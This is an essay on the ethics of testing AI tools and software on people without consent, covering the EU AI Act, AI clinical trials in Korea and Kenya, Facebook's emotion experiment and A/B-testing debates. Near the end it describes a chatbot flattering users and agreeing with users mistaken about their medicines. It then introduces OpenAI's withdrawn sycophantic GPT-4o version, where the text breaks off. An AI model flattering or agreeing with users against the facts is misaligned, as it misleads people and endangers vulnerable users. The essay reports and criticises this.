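Under Article 60(9), the developer is liable "under applicable Union and national liability law" for any damage that its test causes. An injured person must therefore claim under another law, such as the EU Product Liability Directive or national rules on negligence, and prove what that law requires. The clause is not limited to subjects, so the applicant who refused to take part could rely on it too, but only if another law gives her a claim.

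Under Article 57(12), developers testing in sandboxes also remain liable for damage to third parties, but they face no administrative fines for infringing the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. These fines can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most obligations.

Neither clause creates a compensation fund or requires the developer to carry insurance. If a start-up goes bankrupt after a harmful test, an injured person could have a good claim but no one to collect from. Sponsors of drug and medical-device trials in the EU must arrange insurance or something equivalent. Article 60 leaves the existing rules on testing such products in place, so a patient in a clinical trial of an AI diagnostic device may have a claim backed by insurance, while a job applicant in a test of an AI hiring system may not.

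## When can patients be enrolled in an AI trial without consent?

The rules for medical research often let researchers skip consent when a study carries little risk, unlike Article 60 of the EU AI Act. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews of pragmatic trials, which test how well treatments work in routine care. Of the pragmatic trials published between 2014 and 2019, 8.8% had a waiver of consent for at least part of the trial, and the number of such trials is growing. Trials of AI tools that advise clinicians are obvious candidates for a waiver, since the patient never sees the software.

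### The five US criteria

O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, set out what a review board must find before it can waive consent under the Common Rule:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or biological samples, the researchers could not practicably do it with unidentifiable ones.
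4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give subjects additional pertinent information after they have taken part.

Other countries have similar rules. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 national, regional and international guidelines. All of them allow a waiver only if the study poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without one, which has to mean more than inconvenient. The main international guidelines also require the research to have important social value.

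Boards have to use judgement in applying these criteria, and Largent and colleagues note that different boards have reached different decisions about the same study.

### A cardiac-arrest predictor in South Korea

Between April 2025 and March 2026, four South Korean teaching hospitals changed how their wards identify patients who are about to deteriorate. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, called VITAL-MD. The software, DeepCARS, uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. If the risk score passes a threshold, the hospital's rapid response team reviews the patient. The company VUNO makes DeepCARS, and some of its staff co-wrote the trial protocol.

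All four hospitals began with usual care and switched to DeepCARS one after another, in random order. The investigators planned for about 72,700 adult patients and expected the software to flag about 7,000 of them. They expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

The review boards of all four hospitals waived consent. The investigators had argued that the risk was minimal, because the software "supplements standard care" with recommendations that staff may ignore. They also argued that the waiver would not harm patients' rights or welfare, because nobody would lose access to standard care. Finally, they argued that asking everyone for consent was not feasible in such a large study and might bias the sample. US rules do not bind these hospitals, but the five criteria are a good way to test these arguments.

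The claim of minimal risk depends heavily on the word "supplements". But elsewhere in the protocol, Kim and colleagues write that DeepCARS will be "replacing the conventional EWSs", the early warning scores that wards used before. They also set the threshold so that DeepCARS would produce about as many alerts as the old system. If those alerts are for different patients, the response team will reach some people it would have missed before and miss some it would have reached. More patients may gain than lose, but the patients who are newly missed still bear a risk.

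A doctor's freedom to ignore an alert does not protect patients the software fails to flag. Staff can still notice for themselves that someone looks ill, but wards use warning scores because staff sometimes miss the signs.

The minimal-risk claim is also in tension with the trial's purpose. The investigators chose a sample large enough to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among flagged patients, from 6.7% to 4%. The software can achieve this only by changing what staff do, so its mistakes can affect patients too. The risks could still be smaller than the benefits, since an unnecessary alert usually leads only to a wasted visit. That would be a good argument for a tool that added alerts to the existing ones.

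A better defence of the waiver is that the old scores did not work well. Kim and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that conventional scores and response teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests and deaths. They also cite an earlier, non-randomised trial in which DeepCARS was associated with 35% fewer deaths in hospital. On this evidence, a board could reasonably decide that patients would lose little from the change. But the protocol also mentions a different AI tool that had European clearance, performed much worse at a new hospital and needed retraining. None of the four Korean hospitals had used DeepCARS before. The risk therefore depends on how well the software works in these hospitals, and the fact that its advice is optional is little evidence of that. Draft British guidance that Siriwardana and colleagues reviewed treats a clinician's freedom to override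 the software as a condition *in addition to* minimal risk.

Because the investigators considered the risk minimal, they also set no criteria in advance for stopping or changing the use of the software. An independent safety board reviews the data three times, and must look more closely if the rate of cardiac arrests is over 50% higher than in the same season of earlier years. A 40% rise, as large as the fall the investigators hope for, would not trigger this review, although doctors at the hospitals' regular mortality conferences can raise concerns at any time.

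The investigators have a stronger case that seeking consent was impracticable. Each hospital changed its software for every ward at once, and the patients nearest to cardiac arrest are often the least able to discuss a consent form. The number of patients is not enough by itself, because a large trial can hire more people to ask. The trial probably also meets the criterion on identifiable data, because hospital staff need to know whose record is whose to match vital signs with outcomes. They remove identifying details before sending the data on.

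The criterion on rights and welfare is harder to assess. O'Rourke and colleagues point out that some people think everyone has a right to decide whether to be in research, and on that view no waiver could meet the criterion. The regulation leaves the matter to the board. The investigators' reason concerns only access to standard care, and it is less clear than they suggest that patients kept this access if the software replaced part of standard care. Before each hospital switched, DeepCARS calculated scores that ward staff could not see, so some patients may have had a high score that no one acted on. This is defensible, since nobody yet knew whether acting on the scores would help, but patients might want to know about it.

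The trial does worst on giving people information afterwards, because its ethics statement contains no plan to do so. A patient who had a cardiac arrest after the new score failed to flag them might never learn that their hospital was testing it. A US board might still have accepted the omission, since many boards apply this criterion only to studies that deceived people.

### Asking patients in Nairobi

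Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked patients for consent in a Kenyan trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. While a clinician types up a visit, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something seems wrong.

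The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomised groups instead of individual patients. Each group was one clinical officer and that officer's patients. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of a family doctor. Of the 103 officers, 52 had the tool and 51 did not.

In the trial reported by Agweyu and colleagues, research assistants asked patients for written consent before the consultation, and asked guardians on behalf of children. They explained that a tool using AI would assist clinicians, but did not say whether the patient's own clinician had it. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (about 3%) declined. The share of unwilling patients was probably higher, because anyone who did not want follow-up calls was counted as ineligible.

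The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial found no clear effect on patients, although clinicians with the tool kept better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

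An independent safety board reviewed the trial after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping it. Investigators had to report any serious event to the board, the sponsor and the ethics committees within 48 hours. There were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of these 33 events to the tool. These safeguards were especially important because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

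Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms. Among the patients analysed, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. These numbers are so small that the tool could have nearly doubled the odds of these outcomes or cut them by more than half. Detecting a modest difference would take over 100,000 patients, and enrolling them in the same clinics would take more than two years at the rate the research assistants obtained consent. Asking every patient for consent can therefore affect safety as well as convenience, because it can limit how much a trial learns about rare harms.

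The Kenyan trial also provides evidence on whether optional advice is safe. A panel of six family doctors examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully or partly in 77% of cases, but the panel thought the decision to follow or ignore it was justified in only 28%. Most of the advice was good, so many of the unjustified decisions were presumably failures to act on it. Even so, a board should not assume that clinicians will reliably tell good advice from bad.

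### The same clinics, without asking

Earlier in 2025, Penda had tried an almost identical version of AI Consult without asking patients whether they wanted it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered almost 40,000 visits and compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to report not feeling better.

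Amref Health Africa's ethics committee approved both studies. For this one, it decided that the clinics' general consent form was enough because patients would receive the same care in the rollout anyway and the researchers would use only routine data without identifiers. The form covers follow-up calls and the use of data for research once Penda has removed patients' identifying details.

The researchers excluded 11,664 of the 52,409 eligible visits from their analysis because the patient had not agreed to the form. But the form gave patients no way to opt out of the AI itself. Penda had assigned the tool to clinicians, so a patient who refused the form could presumably still see a clinician who was using it.

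The committee's reasoning has some merit. A clinic can adopt new software without asking each patient, and Penda had checked 100 outputs of an earlier version and found none unsafe. However, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls the study a "quality improvement research project", combining two categories that HHS distinguishes. The label matters mainly for what it implies about consent. Penda did not use it to avoid review, since it had both the committee's approval and a government research licence.

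This study also shows how optional advice can become less optional. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their peers. According to OpenAI, the share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell from 35–40% to 20%. This response was sensible, because Penda's managers had found the alerts to be generally good. But a board that waives consent because clinicians can ignore the software should ask what their employer will do if they do. Penda's staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the other group, and found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

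### Why refusing is difficult, and who the subject is

In a drug trial, a patient who refuses doesn't take the drug. Refusing is harder in a cluster-randomised trial because the treatment applies to a whole group. Largent and colleagues cite a US intensive care trial that randomly assigned blocks of seven nights to have a specialist in the hospital or not. No patient could refuse the night's staffing. To exempt a patient who objected to DeepCARS, staff at the Korean hospitals would have had to keep the old score running for one bed.

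Software can sometimes make refusal easier than this. Penda's system could switch AI Consult on or off for each clinician, so a similar system might do the same for each patient. But clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks went by, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. A patient who had the tool switched off would still see a clinician influenced by it, which would make the tool's effect harder to measure.

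When researchers randomise clinicians and measure how they perform, the clinicians are research subjects. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from the clinicians in their trial. Korom and colleagues report asking clinicians for consent only to an anonymous survey, although Penda had randomised them and tracked how they responded to alerts. Clinicians can find it hard to refuse an employer, and they may also worry about liability for following bad advice.

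The clinicians' consent does not cover the patients, who are also subjects. The main result of the 2026 Kenyan trial is the number of patients whose treatment failed, and the Korean trial's will be the number whose hearts stopped. In the Kenyan trial, 570 patients who had agreed to take part saw clinicians who had not, and the researchers had to exclude those patients.

### What consent forms tell people

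Waiving consent deprives patients of less information if the consent form would have told them little. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the consent documents of 114 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. They found that 58% of the documents did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for. Researchers disclosed this more often in their registry entries than in the consent documents. Risks were not mentioned at all in 18.4% of the documents.

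Only 14% of the documents were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written at or below roughly a first-year college level. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read. All the documents guaranteed the right to withdraw, but 44.7% did not explain what would then happen to the person's data, and only four gave the person a choice about it.

The consent forms in the registry may differ from those patients received, and staff may have explained more in person. Su and colleagues did not test what participants understood. Still, the figures suggest that a signature is often weak evidence of informed consent. One response is to improve the forms, for which Su and colleagues propose minimum requirements. These include a plain statement of what the AI does, how much it decides by itself and how care will differ from normal. Their checklist does not require forms to say who pays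 if the AI injures someone.

### Telling patients and consulting them

Researchers who don't ask patients for consent can still tell them about the trial. O'Rourke and colleagues think this should be the default whenever a board waives consent, so that researchers would have to justify telling patients nothing. Patients would know that the people treating them are also studying them, and could raise concerns the board had not thought of. Patients who find out later that they were in a secret study may assume it was dangerous.

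Several US trials have used inexpensive ways to inform patients. In one, clinics put up posters saying that researchers were using anonymous health records and giving a phone number for questions or opting out. In a trial of longer dialysis sessions, patients received a written explanation and could also opt out. The closest example to an AI trial tested software that helps emergency doctors treat opioid addiction. Its organisers put up posters for patients and clinicians, emailed the clinicians and spoke at staff meetings.

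Researchers can notify patients with posters, which are easy to miss, or letters, which cost money. Notification can also change patients' behaviour or lead some to opt out, which can spoil a study of ordinary care. O'Rourke and colleagues leave each review board to decide how to weigh these drawbacks, but say researchers need a compelling reason not to let patients opt out.

Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* is firmer about AI. It argues that disclosure should be the minimum whenever an AI system on trial may affect clinical decisions, because the use of AI is often "silent" to patients and researchers do not yet understand the risks of clinicians working with it. This seems right for trials like VITAL-MD, where low risk is partly an assumption that the trial is testing. The summary also claims that disclosure lets patients keep the right to determine who or what makes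 decisions about their care. Disclosure alone cannot do that in a hospital where everyone gets the software, unless patients can go elsewhere.

As another safeguard, Largent and colleagues recommend discussing the trial beforehand with people like those it will enrol. In surveys, most people prefer to be asked first, but many accept a waiver once they understand that the research could not otherwise happen. Limited evidence suggests that members of minority groups may be less accepting. Consultation lets researchers find out whether this particular waiver is acceptable and change the trial if it isn't.

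The dialysis trial ended early, mainly because patients did not want longer sessions than other people at the same clinic had. The researchers later thought that more consultation might have helped. In a trial of care after a stroke, by contrast, former patients rewrote the notice to participants until they were satisfied that it did not make usual care sound inferior.

The VITAL-MD investigators consulted no patients or members of the public, explaining that the trial worked at the level of hospitals, used routine data and had a waiver of consent. Largent and colleagues would treat the waiver as a reason for consultation, because otherwise nobody would ask patients what they thought. Consultation can improve a trial and expose a bad one, but a panel of volunteers cannot consent on behalf of 70,000 strangers, and an individual who objects still cannot opt out.

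### Does asking everyone bias the sample?

The main argument against requiring consent is that people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. Siriwardana and colleagues note that trial participants tend to be younger and healthier than patients in general, partly because consent forms are hard to read and signing up takes effort. A tool that works for them may fail for others. This also raises a question of justice, because the patients excluded by consent procedures are often poor or already badly served.

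Watson, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research*, looked for non-emergency British trials that had randomised individual patients with waived or delayed consent. They found nine, all of which tried to get more people to attend cancer screening. Asking for consent would have undermined these trials, since people who ignore screening invitations probably ignore research invitations too. Watson and colleagues suggest that only 5–15% might have agreed. A waiver allowed one trial to include over 14,000 people, a third of them from the most deprived fifth of areas.

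In the largest of the nine trials, only 0.14% of 89,917 people opted out. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that most people did not object, but warn that some may not have understood the opt-out or been able to use it. That warning matters more than the low opt-out rate, because only people who attended a lung check received a full explanation of the study. No published trial reported what patients thought of the waiver.

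Bias also varies greatly between trials. In Nairobi, about 97% of eligible patients agreed when asked face to face as they waited for care, so refusals can have distorted the sample very little. Excluding emergencies and people who lacked the capacity to consent distorted it more. On a Korean hospital ward, such people may be the ones who most need the software, so the investigators were right to worry about bias.

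But this objection applies much less to telling patients about the trial than to asking for their consent. A notice on the ward could hardly have changed who had a cardiac arrest. If the investigators feared a notice would lead people to opt out, they could have sent a letter after discharge. Either would also have given a patient whom the software failed, or the patient's family, a reason to ask what had happened.

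## Is testing two versions on users worse than releasing one?

The Korean hospitals and Kenyan clinics had ethics committee approval for their trials. Facebook had no such approval in January 2012, when it hid some posts from the feeds of several hundred thousand users for a week to find out whether emotions spread online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The dispute that followed led to much of the early writing on whether companies need consent for A/B tests.

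### What Facebook did

People's friends post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what each user sees in Facebook's News Feed. In the experiment, which involved 689,003 users, Facebook showed one group fewer of their friends' positive posts and another group fewer negative ones. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

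The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than their control group, and about 0.4 more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote about 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these differences was only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much people vary.

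Kramer and colleagues argued that such small effects still matter on a network of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. If so, the harm matters at that scale too. The researchers did not ask anyone how they felt, and an average cannot show whether the change badly upset a few people.

Kramer worked at Facebook, while Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. Cornell's board had not reviewed the project because Facebook ran the experiment. According to the paper, only Kramer carried out the research, but all three researchers designed it, so the board's reason doesn't account for the Cornell researchers' role in planning the experiment.

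The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose policy is to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He stood by the decision to publish, noting that the Common Rule did not stop the researchers from using Facebook's data. But he called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. According to the American Marketing Association, Kramer apologised after many users complained.

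### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, thinks that much of the hostility to such tests is a mistake, which she calls the "A/B illusion". People are more suspicious of a company that randomly gives users one of two versions than of a company that releases one of them, untested, to everybody. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

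1. The company may give everyone version A without asking them.
2. It may give everyone version B without asking them.
3. In an A/B test each user gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company could not already have given them.
4. Assigning the versions at random does not wrong anyone in itself.

If all four premises are true, the company may test A against B without asking users for consent. It also learns which version is better instead of having to guess.

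*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which Pearson Education randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Critics condemned the test, although nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no messages. Students without the messages attempted more problems. This suggests that Pearson could have made its software worse by adding the messages for everyone without testing them, though attempting more problems is not the same as learning more.

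Teachers who try a new method on a whole class are doing something similar to releasing one version to every user. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, calls this an uncontrolled experiment, in which students run the same risk of inferior teaching as in a controlled one but the teacher can't reliably tell whether the method worked.

### When the premises fail

The first two premises are easy to accept when a test compares two button colours. For larger changes, whether a company may release a version can depend on its reasons. Customers tolerate unannounced changes partly because they assume the company is trying to make something people will want, and a version built only for an experiment does not fit that assumption. Facebook probably never planned to hide people's good news permanently. OkCupid misled some users about how well they matched, but presumably would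 not have wanted to mislead all of them. It is therefore useful to ask of any A/B test whether the company would be willing to release either version to everyone, openly.

Facebook's defenders can reply that nobody knew which feed was worse. Some researchers thought friends' good news made people feel worse by comparison, in which case hiding it would have helped. This reply answers the charge that Facebook knowingly gave some users a worse feed, but it doesn't show that giving everyone that feed would have been acceptable.

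The argument is weakest when a company knows or suspects that one version is worse. Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would reject a trial that gave some people a treatment known to be inferior. When a company only suspects that B is worse, the answer depends on what it would do without the test. If it would have released B to everyone, testing B on half the users exposes fewer people. But A is usually the version people already have, and the company can keep it. Compared with keeping A, the test adds risk for half the users.

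Two versions can also be equally good on average but not for every user. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of A/B tests, warns that a positive average can hide harm to some groups, and that a test can leave its participants much worse off while it runs. A company that looks only at the average may therefore release a version that harms a minority of users, and be more confident in that decision because it ran a test.

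The "better" version in a test can also mean the one that is better for the company. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical test in which a social network that wants more advertising revenue picks the feed that gets more likes. Users may gain nothing from what the network learns.

A commercial motive does not make a test wrong, any more than it makes a release wrong. Meyer told the American Marketing Association that the limits of A/B testing are much like those of business ethics in general, which permit advertising but not false advertising. This seems right, but a test also makes a company better at whatever it is trying to do, including manipulating people. Polonioli and colleagues suspect that many "dark patterns", the manipulative designs now common online, became established after doing well in A/B tests.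 A test that helps only the company also lacks the main merit of experiments, a better product for users.

Tests that measure harm need particular care, but the objection should be to causing harm in order to study it. The Korean investigators are counting cardiac arrests because they hope to prevent them, and a chatbot company is right to watch for signs of distress during a test. The Facebook researchers, by contrast, could confirm that gloom spreads only if their experiment made some people write more gloomily. If critics condemned every test that measured harm, companies would have a reason not to look for it.

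The premise about random assignment is also open to dispute. In 2000, Amazon randomly charged customers different prices for DVDs to see how price affected demand. Either price might have been fine if everyone had paid it, but customers who paid more than others for the same film had a complaint they wouldn't have had under a uniform price. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists unequal treatment among the standard objections to field experiments, along with the Kantian objection that experimenters who don't seek consent use people merely as means.

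Meyer and colleagues answer the point about inequality with the example of a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribe one approved drug and others prescribe another. Patients see whichever doctor is free, so chance already decides which drug they get. Randomising them deliberately would add no inequality and would show which drug works better. This argument works for the clinic but not for Amazon, which could easily have charged everyone the same price.

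A release is also easier to notice than a test. If a company makes its chatbot worse for everyone, users can compare their experiences and journalists can write about it. In a secret test, a user who complains may hear from a friend that the chatbot is working fine. This is a reason to disclose tests, though not necessarily to ask for consent.

### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

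Meyer and colleagues tested whether the A/B illusion is real in 16 studies with 5,873 people, some recruited online from the American public and others on the staff of Geisinger, a US health system. Each person read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. Some participants read that the director had the checklist printed on doctors' badges, and they rated this 3.9 on average. Others read that the director put it on posters, and they rated this 4.4. The rest read that the director ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with a badge or a room with a poster, and they rated this 2.7.

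Other scenarios covered genetic testing, retirement plans, poverty relief and the design of self-driving cars. In the self-driving car scenario, 28% of people objected to an experiment comparing two policies, while 12% objected to one policy and 19% to the other. Only a scenario about basic income showed no clear gap of this kind. Geisinger's clinicians reacted to the medical scenarios much as the public did.

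The researchers also analysed the reasons people gave in four of the studies. Among those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy made this complaint, although the policy descriptions did not mention consent either.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition*. In six studies of company policies, they found that people disliked an experiment no more than the worst policy it contained. If people accepted both policies, they also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent.

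Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain how Meyer's team could have found an aversion to experiments that did not exist. Suppose one dessert contains dairy, which 30% of people cannot eat, and another contains peanuts, which a different 30% cannot eat. Each dessert alone would draw objections from 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns the desserts at random would draw objections from 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. The right comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the policy they like less.

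Each of Meyer's participants rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate this comparison by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the worse policy. They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In the checklist experiment, for example, the director seems to withhold an inexpensive, potentially life-saving reminder from some patients for no stated reason.

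A team that included Meyer then asked each participant to rate all the options (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*). Across five scenarios and 1,955 people, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. In four scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below their own least favourite policy. In the fifth, about self-driving cars, they rated it higher. Opinion was also divided, with 44% of people ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

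Later studies have not settled the matter. According to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies in 2023 and found the aversion only when they copied one of Meyer's studies exactly. It disappeared when they changed the wording, the response options and the range of countries. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the team changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which mattered. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both alternatives. They found little sign of aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, where people could see that experts did not yet know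 the answer.

Surveys about government policy have found more support for experiments. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2024), a majority of a representative sample of 2,114 Dutch people approved of five out of six proposed experiments. About a third agreed that a lack of informed consent was a concern. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about ways to help poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% thought an experiment was the morally best option. But when a separate group knew that their choice could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. Some of them could also earn money from its findings, which may have made it more attractive.

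These studies suggest that many people dislike at least some experiments simply because they are experiments, while many others prefer them to guesswork. Both sides of the dispute agree that people object to a test if it contains something objectionable, so a company that wants to avoid a backlash should first look at the worst version it plans to test. The studies are weaker evidence about consent, because participants mostly judged experiments on other people. Someone who approves of testing refrigerator letters on strangers may feel differently on learning that a company has been testing how a chatbot they confide in talks to them.

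### The case for consent

In 2014 the journalist Katy Waldman quoted Grimmelmann's view that exposing people to something that changes their psychological state is experimentation and requires informed consent. Taken literally, this would cover much advertising. The view is more persuasive when the changes are large, lasting or aimed at people's emotions.

Gleibs (2015), in *The importance of informed consent in social media research*, argues that consent protects people's privacy, autonomy and control. This reason applies even to harmless tests. Meyer and colleagues would say that releasing a single version to everyone takes away just as much control. But they accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on us. So someone who wants consent for tests can consistently want it for major releases too. For example, a chatbot company could let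 users keep the old personality when it introduces a new one.

In a 2017 paper summarised by Polonioli and colleagues, Raquel Benbunan-Fich tries to separate tests that need consent from those that don't. She distinguishes A/B tests, which change what a page looks like, from "C/D" experiments, which change the underlying code to deceive users. For C/D experiments, she proposes a code of conduct, a consent tool like the pop-ups that ask about cookies, and an independent board to hear users' complaints. Whether a test deceives people matters more than whether it changes the code, because a page layout can also mislead people, and most changes to a chatbot's behaviour are hidden from users whether or not they deceive anyone. Cookie pop-ups are a discouraging model for consent, since many people click whatever makes them go away. The complaints board seems more useful, provided users know that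 tests take place.

Polonioli and colleagues do not think that every A/B test raises ethical concerns. They want companies to check whether each test respects people's choices, treats them fairly, avoids harm and does some good. Companies already track business and technical measures during a test to catch problems, and Polonioli and colleagues suggest adding "ethical guardrails" that track harm to users in the same way. These guardrails can protect people who would never have read a consent form, though they don't give anyone a choice about taking part.

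### Can accepting the terms count as consent?

Facebook's researchers wrote that the experiment was consistent with the company's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account, and that accepting it counted as informed consent. Waldman reported that the policy mentioned "research" only vaguely.

Other platforms have relied on similar terms. *Clicking “Accept” Is Not Informed Consent*, an essay published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, criticises an experiment on 20 million LinkedIn users. Over five years, without the users' knowledge, LinkedIn randomly varied its "People You May Know" suggestions and researchers studied how this affected users' chances of getting a job.

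*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on a platform called TipTop, which randomly assigned 1% of its users to a treatment group. According to the paper, users had to opt in to such tests when they accepted the terms, and so were unaware that they were taking part. People who know about an experiment may change their behaviour, so it was useful that users didn't know, but it also meant that they could not have given informed consent.

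It is also doubtful that users understand what they are agreeing to, since few read the terms closely, or that they agree freely if refusing means losing touch with friends or professional contacts.

Terms of service can tell users that the product will change and that different people may see different versions. This is probably enough for a test of two layouts, but accepting the terms doesn't amount to agreeing to a risky or deceptive test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* makes a similar distinction for health researchers. It describes the risk of A/B tests as usually minimal, but recommends that researchers studying sensitive topics or using manipulative methods run the test on a website they control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards.

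### A warmer and a cooler chatbot

Suppose a company has a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million adult users. For two weeks, the company gives half of them a warmer version, which compliments them and asks about their day, and the other half a cooler version, which is brief and businesslike. It wants to know which version people find more helpful. The two are equally accurate, and the company would be happy to release either. Users can change the chatbot's style in their settings.

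Meyer's argument works well here. The company should say publicly that it tests different styles and let people opt out, but it does not need to ask each user first. If it had to ask, it might well guess which version is better and release that one to all 10 million users.

Now suppose staff had noticed the warmer version agreeing with users who were wrong about their medicines. The company would have reason to expect harm, and wanting to measure that harm would not justify a test on 5 million people. It should fix the fault first. If it still needed to know whether the fix worked with real users, it could ask a small group of volunteers to try the fixed version and check their conversations closely.

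Harm to vulnerable users can change the answer even if the average user benefits. Suppose the warmer version raises satisfaction by one point for 98% of its users and lowers it by ten points for the other 2%, perhaps because they are lonely and come to depend on it. The average still rises by 0.78 points, so the company would choose the warmer version, although 100,000 of the 5 million people who had it were worse off. Leaving lonely people out of the test would protect them for two weeks, but they would then get the chosen version with everyone else. It would be better to study them separately, with their consent and with help available. The company should also not choose a version by how often people come back, because people who depend on it would come back often too.

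The company can restore a chatbot's old manner in minutes, but it cannot undo a decision that someone made on the chatbot's advice. Ending the test can also do harm, because a person who has spent six months confiding in an affectionate chatbot may feel rejected if the company suddenly switches them to the cooler version. A long test therefore needs a stronger justification than a short one, and people who have grown attached to a version should be able to keep it, at least for a while.

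Finally, it matters whether users could expect the change. People who use a chatbot to write emails know that its style varies from one update to the next. Someone who pays for a companion with a particular personality has good reason to expect that personality to stay the same. The company should ask that person before changing the personality, whether the change is for half its customers or all of them. If a user asks whether the chatbot's manner is part of a test, the chatbot should not deny it.

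## What have AI companies tested on their users?

OpenAI tested several versions of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT at the time, on some of its users and released the one they liked best in April 2025. That version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Later that year the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

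### How the flattering version got through

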